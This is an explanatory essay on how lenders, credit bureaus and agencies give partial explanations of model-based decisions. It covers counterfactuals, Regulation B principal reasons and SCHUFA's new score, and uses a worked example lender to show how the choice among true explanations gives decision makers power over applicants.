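# Partial disclosure of decision-making models: the power it gives decision makers and the conflict with trade secrets

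## What is disclosed and what is withheld

Partial disclosure means telling a person some facts about how a model assessed them while keeping the rest of the model hidden. A bank does this when it uses a model to turn down a loan application and sends the applicant a short list of reasons. Credit bureaus, employers and public agencies that use statistical models to sort people do it too. The decision maker is the firm or agency that uses the model, including a bureau that only produces the scores others use to decide. The decision subject is the person being assessed.

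Many decision subjects get no usable explanation. In a survey published by vzbv (2025), the umbrella group of Germany's consumer organisations, 40% of the people who had failed to get a loan or an instalment purchase said they were given no reason. Another 24% were given a reason but could not understand it. Even when an explanation is clear, someone has had to decide what to leave out of it, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) explain in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

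### Inputs, weights, score and threshold

A scoring model turns facts about a person, its inputs (which computer scientists also call features), into a number. In the simplest kind of model, each input is multiplied by a weight, a number that sets how much the input counts, and the score is the sum of the results. The decision maker then compares the score with a threshold, such as the lowest score at which it will lend.

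An invented lender, the example lender, makes this concrete. It uses three inputs and computes

score = 2 × income + 5 × years in current job − debt,

with income and debt in thousands of dollars. A score of 90 earns a loan at 18% interest, and a score of 100 earns one at 9%. One applicant earns $40,000 a year, has spent two years in her job and owes $10,000. Her score is 2 × 40 + 5 × 2 − 10 = 80, so the lender refuses her.

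The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the decision changes. For this lender, it is every combination of income, tenure and debt that gives a score of exactly 90. On a graph with one axis per input, these combinations form a plane, and the applicant is on the side where the lender refuses applications. A parallel plane at a score of 100 separates the expensive loans from the cheap ones. If her tenure and debt stay the same, she reaches the first boundary at an income of $45,000.

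Real models are usually larger and often less regular. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, which some 11,000 companies can access, according to Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*. Until this year, its scores drew on roughly 100 criteria. A model learned from data can contain millions of interdependent variables, and then neither income nor debt has a single weight. The effect of a factor can also reverse as it increases. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, two to four years in a job count in an applicant's favour, and five or more count against her.

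### Publishing the model, describing it, explaining one decision

A decision maker can disclose a model to very different degrees. It can publish the whole model. For the example lender, this would take five numbers (the three weights and the two thresholds). Anyone who had them could work out any applicant's result, including results for people who have not applied yet.

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score with twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points, which it calls completely transparent. A person who has never had a payment default gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. If a default is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score at all. According to SCHUFA, a person's oldest credit card earns no points if it is less than six months old and 81 points from fifteen years. Twenty years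 at one address earn 94 points. In Jäger's table, the minimum points for the twelve criteria add up to 100 and the maximum points to 999. These are the two ends of SCHUFA's scale, so no hidden thirteenth criterion can be affecting the total.

Even so, a consumer who has the table cannot predict whether a bank will lend to her. SCHUFA supplies the score, but the bank sets the threshold, which is not public. Jäger points out that some banks also apply their own criteria and check income and spending. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), summarising research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, also describes a separate mortgage score that lenders query about 300 times a week, and a pool of 40 criteria from which some large clients can receive additional data. SCHUFA rejects the charge that it broke a promise, saying that it never undertook to offer only one score and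 that the new one merely replaces six older industry scores by the end of 2028.

Published weights also don't explain why an input should count. After SCHUFA changed its scoring system, consumers complained to advice centres that their rating had fallen although nothing in their finances had changed. One of them, with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts, had a score of 695. Another asked what his flat had to do with his finances. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects these cases, which advisers picked out as striking, so they don't show how common such complaints are. They do suggest that someone can add up a score without being able to make sense of it.

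A decision maker can instead describe its model in general terms. For its older industry scores, SCHUFA lists types of data, such as previous payment defaults and credit utilisation, and adds that the number, type and duration of defaults can enter the score. This tells a reader what sort of information may count, but not how much it counts or whether it counted in her case. The example lender could similarly write that it considers income, employment and existing debts, which would be equally true for every applicant, accepted or refused. German law now requires more. Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa* that since 20 November 2026 SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most.

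The remaining option is to explain a single decision to the person it concerns, without disclosing the model itself. Researchers and regulators have focused on this option, which has two well-developed forms.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law. In their example, a lender turns down a person with an income of £30,000, who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan.

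Their definition is more exact than the illustration. Suppose the model returned score *p* because certain inputs had the values *v₁*, *v₂* and so on. A counterfactual explanation gives other values, *v₁′*, *v₂′* and so on, for the same inputs, such that the model would have returned a different score *p′* if everything else had stayed constant. Ideally the new values are as close to the old ones as possible. Wachter and colleagues leave open how to measure closeness, for example how to weigh a thousand dollars against a year of employment. They also note that several different counterfactuals may often serve a person better than the nearest one.

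One such explanation for the refused applicant is: "If your income had been $45,000, you would have received the loan." This is accurate, since 2 × 45 + 5 × 2 − 10 = 90, and it gives her a specific target. But from this explanation alone she cannot tell that her debt and her time in the job also affected the result, or that ten more points would halve her interest rate.

Counterfactual explanations disclose little about the model by design. Wachter and colleagues want an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or change the next one, and they argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. A counterfactual describes how the outcome depends on facts in the outside world. It can be given for a model with three inputs or millions of variables, and the recipient does not need to understand the model.

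### Principal reasons

The other form is much older. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notify her that she has a right to them. Under the regulation's text, reproduced on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score, so the example lender could not comply by writing "you scored 80 and we require 90."

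The lender has to disclose fairly little. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, sets no fixed number of reasons but notes that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness will be unclear to the applicant, such as "age of automobile". The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without stating whether the residence was too short.

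The CFPB accepts several methods for picking the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark and names the factors on which she falls furthest below their average. Suppose that the example lender's narrowly successful applicants earn $46,000 on average, have three years in their jobs and owe $16,000. They score 92 points for income, 15 for tenure and −16 for debt, 91 in all. The refused applicant scores 80, 10 and −10, so she is 12 points behind on income, 5 behind on tenure and 6 ahead on debt. Income is her largest shortfall, and the lender can report it with a phrase from the regulation's sample form, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested."

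That phrase and the counterfactual both concern income, but she can do different things with them because only the counterfactual gives a figure. The principal reason also omits the passing mark.

### Feature-highlighting explanations

Barocas and colleagues call both forms feature-highlighting explanations, which are meant to teach a person something about her own case by naming particular features that mattered in it. The two forms use different tests of what matters. In a counterfactual explanation, a feature matters if changing it would have reversed the outcome. In a principal-reason explanation, at least by the method above, a feature matters if the applicant lags far behind some comparison group on it, and the calculation need not involve the decision boundary.

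Principal reasons and counterfactual explanations also serve different purposes. Principal reasons work as a justification, because a person deserves to know what the lender held against her even if she can do nothing about it. Counterfactual explanations work as advice about the next application. An applicant who receives only advice may never find out that some other feature weighed heavily against her, while a justification alone may identify her worst deficiency but leave out an easier way to qualify.

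Both kinds of explanation are grouped as feature-highlighting explanations because they show the person a few selected features and leave out the others, without disclosing the model. The consequences of selecting therefore apply to both, and a decision usually has more than one true explanation to select from. A lender's letter that mentions two of SCHUFA's twelve criteria would be a feature-highlighting explanation, but SCHUFA's points table is not, since it covers all twelve and applies to everyone alike.

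The form appeals to firms because it allows models of any complexity and a computer can generate it for each decision. It also appears to satisfy legal duties in both the United States and Europe, and it lets firms keep their models secret.

### Reasons for withholding the rest

Wachter and colleagues and Barocas and colleagues between them give four reasons for not disclosing more. A model may have so many inputs, related in such complicated ways, that a full account would overwhelm the person receiving it. Applicants who knew the model could game it by changing the inputs without changing the quality they are meant to measure, for instance by moving a debt into a relative's name shortly before applying. The model may be a trade secret, roughly information that is worth money because competitors do not have it. Full disclosure might also infringe others' rights, above all the privacy of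 people whose data the decision maker holds.

These reasons are stronger in some cases than in others. The example lender cannot cite length, because its whole model fits on one line, and SCHUFA's move from about 100 criteria to twelve shows that a decision maker has some control over how long its model is. Gaming is a greater worry for inputs that applicants can change quickly, such as which card holds a debt, than for those they cannot, such as the age of their oldest card. Secrecy is the only reason that directly serves the decision maker's commercial interest, and a firm may invoke it for a model of any size.

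### A new power, and a costly remedy

Barocas and colleagues argue that the need to withhold information creates three tensions. The first is that a decision maker has to judge what is best for the applicant to give her useful advice, and has to look into her private life to find out, which reduces the autonomy that the explanation was supposed to serve. The second is that partial disclosure gives the decision maker a new power over her. Explanations were supposed to give the applicant some control, but because a lender chooses which facts she hears, it gains influence over what she does next, in addition to its existing power to refuse her. It may use this influence to help her, by guessing what would suit her best, or to steer her towards whatever earns it the most. The example lender would be tempted to give an explanation that aims at a score of 90, which leads to a loan at 18%, instead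 of one that aims at 100, which leads to a loan at 9%.

Several researchers have proposed giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, or an interactive tool that shows how changing an input affects the result. This would leave the lender less room to choose on the applicant's behalf. But each additional answer also reveals information about the model, and Barocas and colleagues warn that enough answers could allow someone to reconstruct it. Firms worried about their intellectual property, or about people gaming the model, are therefore unlikely to let applicants explore freely.

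Their case rests on reasoning and examples; they did not measure any of these effects. The claim about power depends on whether an applicant would act differently if she knew what the lender left out, and whether the lender profits from her not knowing. The claim about reconstruction is closer to arithmetic, since one can count how many explanations it takes to recover the five numbers the example lender has to protect. That count will be very different for a model with millions of variables.

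## Why one decision has many true explanations

The example lender can explain its refusal in several ways, all of them true. Discretion over explanations is the decision maker's freedom to choose among them. The power that Barocas and colleagues worry about depends on this freedom, since a lender with only one true explanation would have no choice about what to tell the applicant.

Choosing among true explanations is different from lying or making an error. Suppose the lender wrote that $5,000 less debt would have been enough. That is false, because it would have raised her score only from 80 to 85. The statement would be a lie if the lender knew this, and an error if a clerk had copied the figure from an old version of the model. Giving her postcode as a reason would also be false, because the model doesn't use postcodes. Anyone with access to the model could catch these false statements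 by checking them against it, but that check doesn't stop the lender from choosing among true explanations, because all of them would pass.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, studies providers who knowingly pick the explanation that suits them from a set of technically correct ones. It distinguishes this from fabricating explanations and from accidentally picking a bad one because the provider doesn't know what the recipient needs. But a firm has discretion even when it doesn't use it deliberately. A programmer who accepts a software package's default settings also chooses, on the firm's behalf, which true explanation thousands of people will receive.

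### Three changes that reach the pass mark

The refused applicant, who scored 80, needs ten more points. She would gain them with $5,000 more income, two more years in her job, or by clearing her whole $10,000 debt. Each of these gives a true counterfactual explanation. So do combinations, such as $3,000 more income together with $4,000 less debt, and there are infinitely many of them.

A lender that wants to explain its decision in one sentence has to choose which change to mention. The usual advice is to choose the smallest, but comparing dollars with years requires a common scale. If income and debt are measured in thousands of dollars and tenure in years, the change in tenure is the smallest, at 2 compared with 5 for income and 10 for debt. If the lender records tenure in months, the same change becomes 24, and the change in income is the smallest.

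Researchers avoid this problem by dividing each change by the typical spread of that input in the lender's data. According to Barocas and colleagues, most work on counterfactuals uses the median absolute deviation, which is the middle value of people's distances from the median. Suppose the spreads are $10,000 for income, one year for tenure and $8,000 for debt. The three changes then have these distances:

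- income: 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5
- tenure: 2 ÷ 1 = 2
- debt: 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25

Income is the nearest change, so the lender tells her about that. Suppose the lender's past applicants had differed much more in how long they had held their jobs, with a spread of eight years. The distance for tenure would fall to 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the lender would tell her about tenure instead. The switch happens once the spread passes four years, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. The spread describes other people and doesn't affect whether she would find it easier to earn more or to wait.

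The explanation also depends on how the lender adds up distances. If it sums the scaled changes, the nearest point in a model like this one always changes a single input. With the original spreads that input is income, so the letter would mention only income. If the lender uses straight-line distance with the same spreads, the nearest point combines about $4,090 more income, five more weeks in the job and $1,310 less debt, so the letter would mention all three.

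### The two methods in Regulation B

Lenders have a similar choice when they select the principal reasons for denying credit. The CFPB's commentary accepts a comparison of the applicant with people who narrowly passed (the near-pass method) or with the average of everyone who applied (the all-applicants method).

Suppose that the example lender's near-pass applicants earn $42,000 on average, have five years in their jobs and owe $19,000. Its applicants as a whole earn $46,000, have three years and owe $22,000. In points:

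| Factor | Refused applicant | Near-pass average | Her shortfall | All-applicants average | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 84 | 4 | 92 | 12 |
| Years in job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Debt | −10 | −19 | none (9 ahead) | −22 | none (12 ahead) |
| Total | 80 | 90 | 10 | 85 | 5 |

Her main problem is the short time in her job under the near-pass method, but her income under the all-applicants method. A lender could send either letter and accurately describe what its model scored. The near-pass result also depends on which applicants happen to pass narrowly. With the near-pass group assumed earlier, who earned $46,000 and had three years in their jobs, her largest shortfall was income.

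The example also shows a limit to this discretion, because the commentary does not object to a lender giving up to four reasons and this model has only three inputs. If the lender lists every factor on which the applicant lags, both methods produce tenure and income, in a different order. The choice of method matters more when the lender must pick four reasons from dozens of factors.

Debt does not appear in either letter. She owes less than both groups, so debt cannot count as a reason for the refusal under either method, even though paying it off would have got her the loan.

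The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. The two methods can give different results, so the range of acceptable answers is at least as wide as the gap between them. Barocas and colleagues found no public discussion of how firms choose their reasons, and say it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

### Target, cost and links between inputs

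Barocas and colleagues identify further choices that a lender has to make before it can explain a decision. One is which outcome the explanation should aim for. All the counterfactuals above lead to a score of 90 and a loan at 18%. To reach 100 and the 9% loan, the applicant would need $10,000 more income or four more years in her job. Paying off all her debt would bring her only to 90, so an explanation that aims for the 9% loan would have to drop that option from the three single changes. The lender may consider its profit when it chooses the outcome, but it has to choose one regardless.

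The decision maker must also choose how to consider how hard each change would be for the person. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job six months longer. If a raise would take six months of exhausting work, he may as well wait. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, income is the more useful factor to mention. The lender generally does not know which is true. If the aim is to justify the decision rather than advise him, the factors he cannot change may be the ones he most needs to hear about, for instance because they give him grounds to contest the refusal.

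The third choice is whether to account for links between inputs. "If your income had been $45,000, you would have received the loan" is true only with everything else held constant. Suppose the applicant acts on it by taking a new job at $45,000. Her tenure drops to zero and her score is 2 × 45 + 0 − 10 = 80, the same as before. In a new job she would need $50,000. If she stays where she is for a year and then gets a raise, $42,500 is enough, because the additional year is worth five points. The figure in the letter is accurate if nothing else changes, but wrong for both ways she is likely to raise her income. A lender could build such links into its explanations, but it would first have to guess what she will do.

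An explanation can also be true but unhelpful when a decision has more than one sufficient ground. An applicant who fails on two independent grounds can receive a true reason, fix that problem and be denied again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain denied requests, therefore rates truth and usefulness separately. In one version of its task, the model explains a denial of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and is given every set of facts that would have been enough on its own for the denial. A judge then rates from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons are true, and separately whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly those facts.

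### Experiments with rival explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, study the same problem in models trained on data. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own system, from adversarial ones, in which the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Having many explanations can help the engineers, but it also lets a bank choose how to explain a refusal. Bordt and colleagues identify four things the bank can vary.

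Different explanation methods can attribute the same prediction to different inputs. Researchers trained a model on twelve facts about people in 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and it was right for 87% of the people in the test set. They then used four methods to explain its prediction for one person. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by comparing the person with a reference population, gave a large share to age. DiCE, which looks for changes to the inputs that would have changed the prediction, gave the largest share to capital gains.

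The explanation also depends on the settings of the method. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to random variations on a person's record, and its results depend on how many variations it draws and how far they range. The results of counterfactual methods depend on the measure of distance, as in the calculation above. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each borrower, a single counterfactual method could give each person more than 100 different explanations.

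The explanation of a decision can depend on which model produced it. On a set of diabetes patients, two types of model made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical borrower from one model and tried them on another that had reached the same decision, and fewer than half still worked. On breast cancer data, there were many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement for a linear model, but none for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with a similar error rate.

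SHAP explains a decision by comparing it with a reference population. In a small artificial dataset with two groups of people, changing the reference from one group to everybody moved almost the entire explanation from one input to the other.

These experiments show that the choice exists, but not how often it would alter a real letter. The datasets are small and standard, the figures show a handful of people, and some of a hundred counterfactuals may differ too little to count as different advice. Bordt and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so even an expert who took it apart would not find one. The example lender suggests that complexity isn't the root cause, because its five numbers are fully known and the main reason for its refusal still depends on the comparison group. Complexity and secrecy make the alternatives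 harder for an outsider to see.

Goethals and colleagues ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no answer. Another changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and one changed all fourteen entries. Some algorithms also contain a random step, so a provider could rerun them until it liked the result. They cite research in which most developers settled such disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference.

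### How often the answer changes

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to methods that divide a prediction among inputs, reports a comparison of six such methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between them was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods put the inputs in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The guide adds that the methods often compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree.

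This is a fair point about the mathematics, and the near-pass and all-applicants methods also measure different things. But an applicant cannot tell from a letter that reads "length of employment" which comparison produced that reason. Bordt and colleagues anticipated this reply. They contrasted methods that measure different things because a provider is free to switch between them.

Other studies keep the explanation method fixed and change the model or its inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that when different kinds of models make the same predictions, SHAP can still give different explanations of which inputs mattered. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives a more reassuring result from 120 cases in which numerical inputs were grouped into bands, such as age ranges. One grouping into three bands shifted about 5% of the total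 weight in SHAP's explanations, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the list. The top of the list never changed, so someone who read only the first three reasons would have seen no difference. With LIME and five or more bands, the shifts were no larger than the differences between two runs on the same data.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) come closest to the position of a lender writing refusal letters. They simulated credit records, trained a model on 100,000 of them and set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 who had narrowly passed. They explained the gap in scores with baseline Shapley attribution, which swaps the refused applicant's characteristics into a passing record one group at a time, in every possible order, and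 averages the effect of each group.

Switching between two sets of applicants who narrowly passed, as the comparison group, changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. One set was a random draw, and the other consisted of the people whose records the model's decision trees handled most like the refused applicant's. A lender could plausibly defend either set as a version of the near-pass method, because both consist of people just inside the pass mark, although Sudjianto and Burakov note that the regulation's text does not specifically address this kind of calculation.

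One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $30,800. Applicants chosen at random from those who narrowly passed also used 53% of their limits, on average. Compared with them, the late payments explained more than the entire gap, because other factors counted in the applicant's favour. The age of the credit file came next. Card use did not count against the applicant at all, so even a list of four reasons would have left it out. The narrow passers who were similar to the applicant had all paid late at some point, but they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, card use was the leading reason, with almost twice the weight of the late payments, and the age of the file was no longer a reason. The case is not typical, because Sudjianto and Burakov chose it for its unusually large shift in reasons.

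They also found that when they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the model with one built by different software, the leading reason stayed the same for 94% to 97% of applicants. Changing the model had a much smaller effect here than Bordt and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because of the large training sample and the use of six broad groups of characteristics. In this simulation, a lender that wanted a different leading reason would have had much more success changing the comparison group than rebuilding its model.

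### Whether "actual reasons" settles the matter

Regulation B greatly limits US lenders' freedom to choose among true explanations, because it requires them to give the "actual reasons" for a refusal. If a lender refuses people automatically for some fact, such as a bankruptcy, it must disclose that fact. In such cases, there may be only one possible reason to give and hardly any discretion. If the lender screens applicants first by score and then by human review, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

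The requirement does less to determine the explanation when a score adds up many factors. Every factor in the example lender's formula was actually scored, and the official methods identify different factors as the principal one. The rule requires the lender to give a true explanation, but several explanations are true.

Testing explanations for accuracy may not identify the best one, because the tests can disagree. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved, and they have devised many tests of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the factors that an explanation names and measures how far the score falls. Another, sufficiency,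 keeps only the named factors and measures how much of the score remains.

One of their examples, which they use for a different purpose, shows how these two tests can conflict on the same model, though both are reasonable. A short credit history and heavy card use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. If the lender can give one reason, the short history scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing it cuts the risk by 4, while removing the late payments cuts it by 3. But the late payments score higher on sufficiency, because they add 3 units on their own, while a short history with no other problem adds none.

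Shanklin and colleagues use these numbers to examine a procedure for writing refusal notices that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank applied to patent. The procedure uses baseline Shapley attribution, which splits the joint effect equally between the short history and the heavy card use, 2 units each. A notice with two reasons would then list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card use alone would cut the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the card-use entry in the applicant's file were a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

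Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the result also fails in some cases. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports some choices over others. A notice should explain why the lender refused an application it might have approved, so it makes sense to compare the applicant with someone close to the approval standard. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for this, but their illustration uses a profile well inside the approved range. The same reasoning would favour the near-pass method over the all-applicants method, although the commentary allows both. Shanklin and colleagues find no rule in the law or its purposes for which factor to name first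 when factors act jointly.

### Whether people are any different

Another objection is that human explanations are selective too. A loan officer who rejects an applicant gives two or three reasons and leaves out the rest, and Regulation B requires only that the stated reasons relate to factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. On this view, it would be odd to require complete explanations from a model when no person gives them.

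People chose which true explanation to give before they used models. But Bordt and colleagues suggest that we trust human explanations for reasons that may not apply to explanations of a model's decisions. We can question a human expert, check her explanations against later events or take them to another expert. An expert who expects to deal with us again also has a reason to be truthful. A loan applicant who receives one letter from a lender she may never deal with again has few of these safeguards.

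Software also lets a lender change its explanations on a larger scale than loan officers can. Officers choose reasons differently from one another, and probably from one day to the next. If the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov is a guide, a lender that changes the comparison group in its software could change the leading reason in about a third of its letters at once. It can also compute the letters that different comparison groups would produce before it sends any, while an officer may not know which factor influenced her most. This makes the choice of reasons easier to exploit, but also easier to audit. Anyone with the weights and the averages could produce the table of shortfalls above in a few minutes, but the applicant has neither.

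## How selective explanations make people dependent on the decision maker

A refused loan applicant relies partly on the facts in the lender's letter to decide whether to look for another job, pay off a debt or give up. Barocas and colleagues worry that choosing those facts gives the lender power over her, because she cannot see the ones it left out.

The lender does not have to mean any harm. An accurate letter, sent in good faith, can still lead her to a bad decision.

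### A letter that leaves out one condition

The example lender tells the refused applicant only that $5,000 more income would have been enough, so she takes a new job at $45,000 and applies again. Her score is still 80, because the raise adds ten points and her lost tenure takes ten away.

The lender refuses her again. Its software searches for the nearest change, which is again to her income, and gives her a new target of $50,000. As she sees it, she met the first target and the lender replaced it with a higher one. If she had stayed in her old job at her old salary, she would have reached 90 points after two more years. In the new job at $45,000 she also needs two years, so the move has brought the loan no closer, although she has a higher salary. A smaller raise would have set her back. At $43,000, more than halfway to the first target, her score in a new job would be 76.

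Barocas and colleagues describe the general problem that a person may change an input the explanation left out, not knowing that it counts. Here the lender only needed to add "and you had stayed in your current job". Software tends to omit such conditions by default. According to *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, 2022), most methods for generating this kind of advice assume that a person can change each input independently of the others. The usual alternative is a causal model, which specifies how a change in one input affects the others, but often nobody knows enough to write one.

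Pawelczyk and colleagues built a method that instead learns from data how other inputs vary with the ones a person is advised to change. In their experiments, its advice was reliable and asked for only small changes. It might not help this applicant, because a lender's higher-income borrowers may well have been in their jobs longer, whereas her tenure would restart at zero.

A notice of principal reasons could have protected her better than the counterfactual did. If the lender had listed both income and length of employment, she would at least have known that her time in the job counted. Barocas and colleagues give no figures on how often people run into this problem, and they call for research into what people do after receiving an explanation.

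### Why she has to trust the letter

The applicant knows less than the lender, cannot check what it tells her, and has to act on it anyway. These problems usually occur together, but they are separate, and a remedy for one may not solve the others.

Unequal information by itself gives the lender little power. A railway passenger, for example, knows far less than the operator about how it schedules trains, but she soon finds out whether the timetable was right.

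The applicant finds out only after she has left her old job, and even then she cannot tell from the second refusal whether the lender left out an input, changed its model, made a clerical error or lied to her. An outside examiner may not be able to help much either. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanation methods leave a firm enough freedom to produce explanations that neither the person concerned nor an examiner can contest. In the lender example, an examiner who had the model's weights could list the other explanations the lender might have given, but could not show that the one it chose was false.

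Advice is also the wrong kind of information for finding out whether a decision was mistaken. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, from contestability, which it defines as having information one can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. A person seeking recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the advice matches the model, whereas a person contesting a decision suspects a mistake, which the firm may prefer that she not find.

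Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer's model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer's software would report only the first, because it is the smaller change by the model's measure of distance. Kenji could then spend a year gaining experience when he already had grounds to challenge the rejection. A single explanation will rarely provide both good advice and grounds for a challenge, because good advice concerns things a person can change, while the strongest grounds for a challenge often concern things they cannot, such as race or age.

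Ruling out discrimination would take many explanations. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. To detect this, someone has to test both changes together as well as each one alone. If each characteristic has two values, two characteristics require three tests, five require 31 and ten require 1,023.

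Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing. The applicant in the example could have used one query to learn that the lender would still refuse her in the job she was about to accept, with an income of $45,000 and no time in the role.

How far the applicant relies on the letter depends on how badly she needs the loan and where else she can get it. Going to other lenders only partly reduces her dependence, because they may use different models, and Bordt and colleagues found that a change that leads one model to approve an applicant often fails with another. The advice is therefore most useful with the lender that gave it, and an applicant who has worked for a year towards one lender's target depends heavily on that lender keeping the same criteria. Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender would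 have to honour even if it had since changed its model. That would help if the model changed, but it would be less clear what the lender owed to someone who had raised her income and lost her tenure in the process.

### The autonomy paradox

Explanations are supposed to respect a person's autonomy, her ability to run her own life. Barocas and colleagues argue that a decision maker cannot give a truly useful partial explanation without reducing that autonomy, which they call the autonomy paradox.

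Their argument assumes that explanations must leave things out. A large model is too big to explain in full, but the lender in the example has a short formula and faces the paradox only because it wants to keep that formula secret.

Whether a decision maker can safely leave something out of an explanation depends on the person's circumstances. To advise the applicant well, the lender would need to know whether she could get a raise in her current job, how soon she needs the money, and whether she is caring for a parent or saving to go back to university. Barocas and colleagues mention a man who wants to change jobs for better health insurance and would be worse off if he followed a lender's advice to stay in his job. The income target in the lender example also depends on whether the applicant plans to change jobs.

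The lender knows none of this. It can guess, which is paternalistic because it then decides for her what would suit her best, or it can find out, for instance from her social media accounts.

But when the lender finds this out, it intrudes on the applicant's privacy, which Barocas and colleagues regard as part of autonomy. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that passing on people's information violates their privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which they shared it. If lenders read people's posts to friends, people might choose or hide their friends to protect their credit. So the lender has to reduce the applicant's autonomy in one way to increase it in another.

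The weakest step is the assumption that the lender must either guess or investigate. The lender could also offer her several options or a tool for exploring the model, and let her choose without telling it anything about her life. The drawback for the lender is that it would reveal more of its model. Much of the paradox therefore comes from secrecy, at least for models simple enough for a person to explore.

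Barocas and colleagues also concede that the exchange can be worth it. Someone who finds the full model overwhelming may prefer to disclose private facts and receive advice that fits her, and she may have more control over her life as a result. They compare her to a client who reveals private matters to a lawyer, leaves important decisions to the lawyer and often gets answers she cannot understand. Hardly anyone would say that the client has lost her autonomy, which suggests that intrusion and dependence alone are not enough to undermine it.

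The difference, on their account, is that a lawyer has a fiduciary duty to act in her client's best interests and a lender does not. Clients can also choose their lawyer, dismiss her or get a second opinion, while the lender is the other party to the contract the applicant wants to sign. The lender's advice is more like what a house buyer hears from the seller's lawyer. It may be true and even helpful, but a careful buyer would not rely on it alone. Barocas and colleagues suggest that the solution may depend more on the decision maker's power and the constraints on it than on the quality of the explanation.

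### Dependence on the state

Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* (Journal of Politics, October 2025) makes a similar argument about governments, which often leave people with no one else to turn to. Pamuk distinguishes power-to, a person's ability to bring about what she wants, from power-over, the capacity to change what someone else does. A correct counterfactual explanation increases the recipient's power-to, because she now knows one way to get the permit or the benefit. But she learns little from it about the reasons for the decision or the reliability of the procedure, so she has to take it on authority and can only act on it or ignore it. The officials and engineers who determine which counterfactual she gets therefore gain power over her, and she cannot tell whether they considered her interests.

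Pamuk argues that even when advice is optional, people effectively have no choice but to follow it if the goal is important enough. Some US child protection agencies use models to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system also telling parents what they must do to keep their child, from being on time for appointments to getting mental health treatment or moving house. Parents would have to try, even if they resented the advice and could not see how it related to the child's safety. They would be better placed than parents who got no explanation, but Pamuk still considers this a form of subjection.

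Caseworkers already tell parents such things, so Pamuk has to show that an algorithm makes matters worse. Parents can argue their case to a caseworker, and automation removes that opportunity. Advice from a model is also less likely to make intuitive sense. Both points are convincing, though an agency could keep a caseworker alongside the model.

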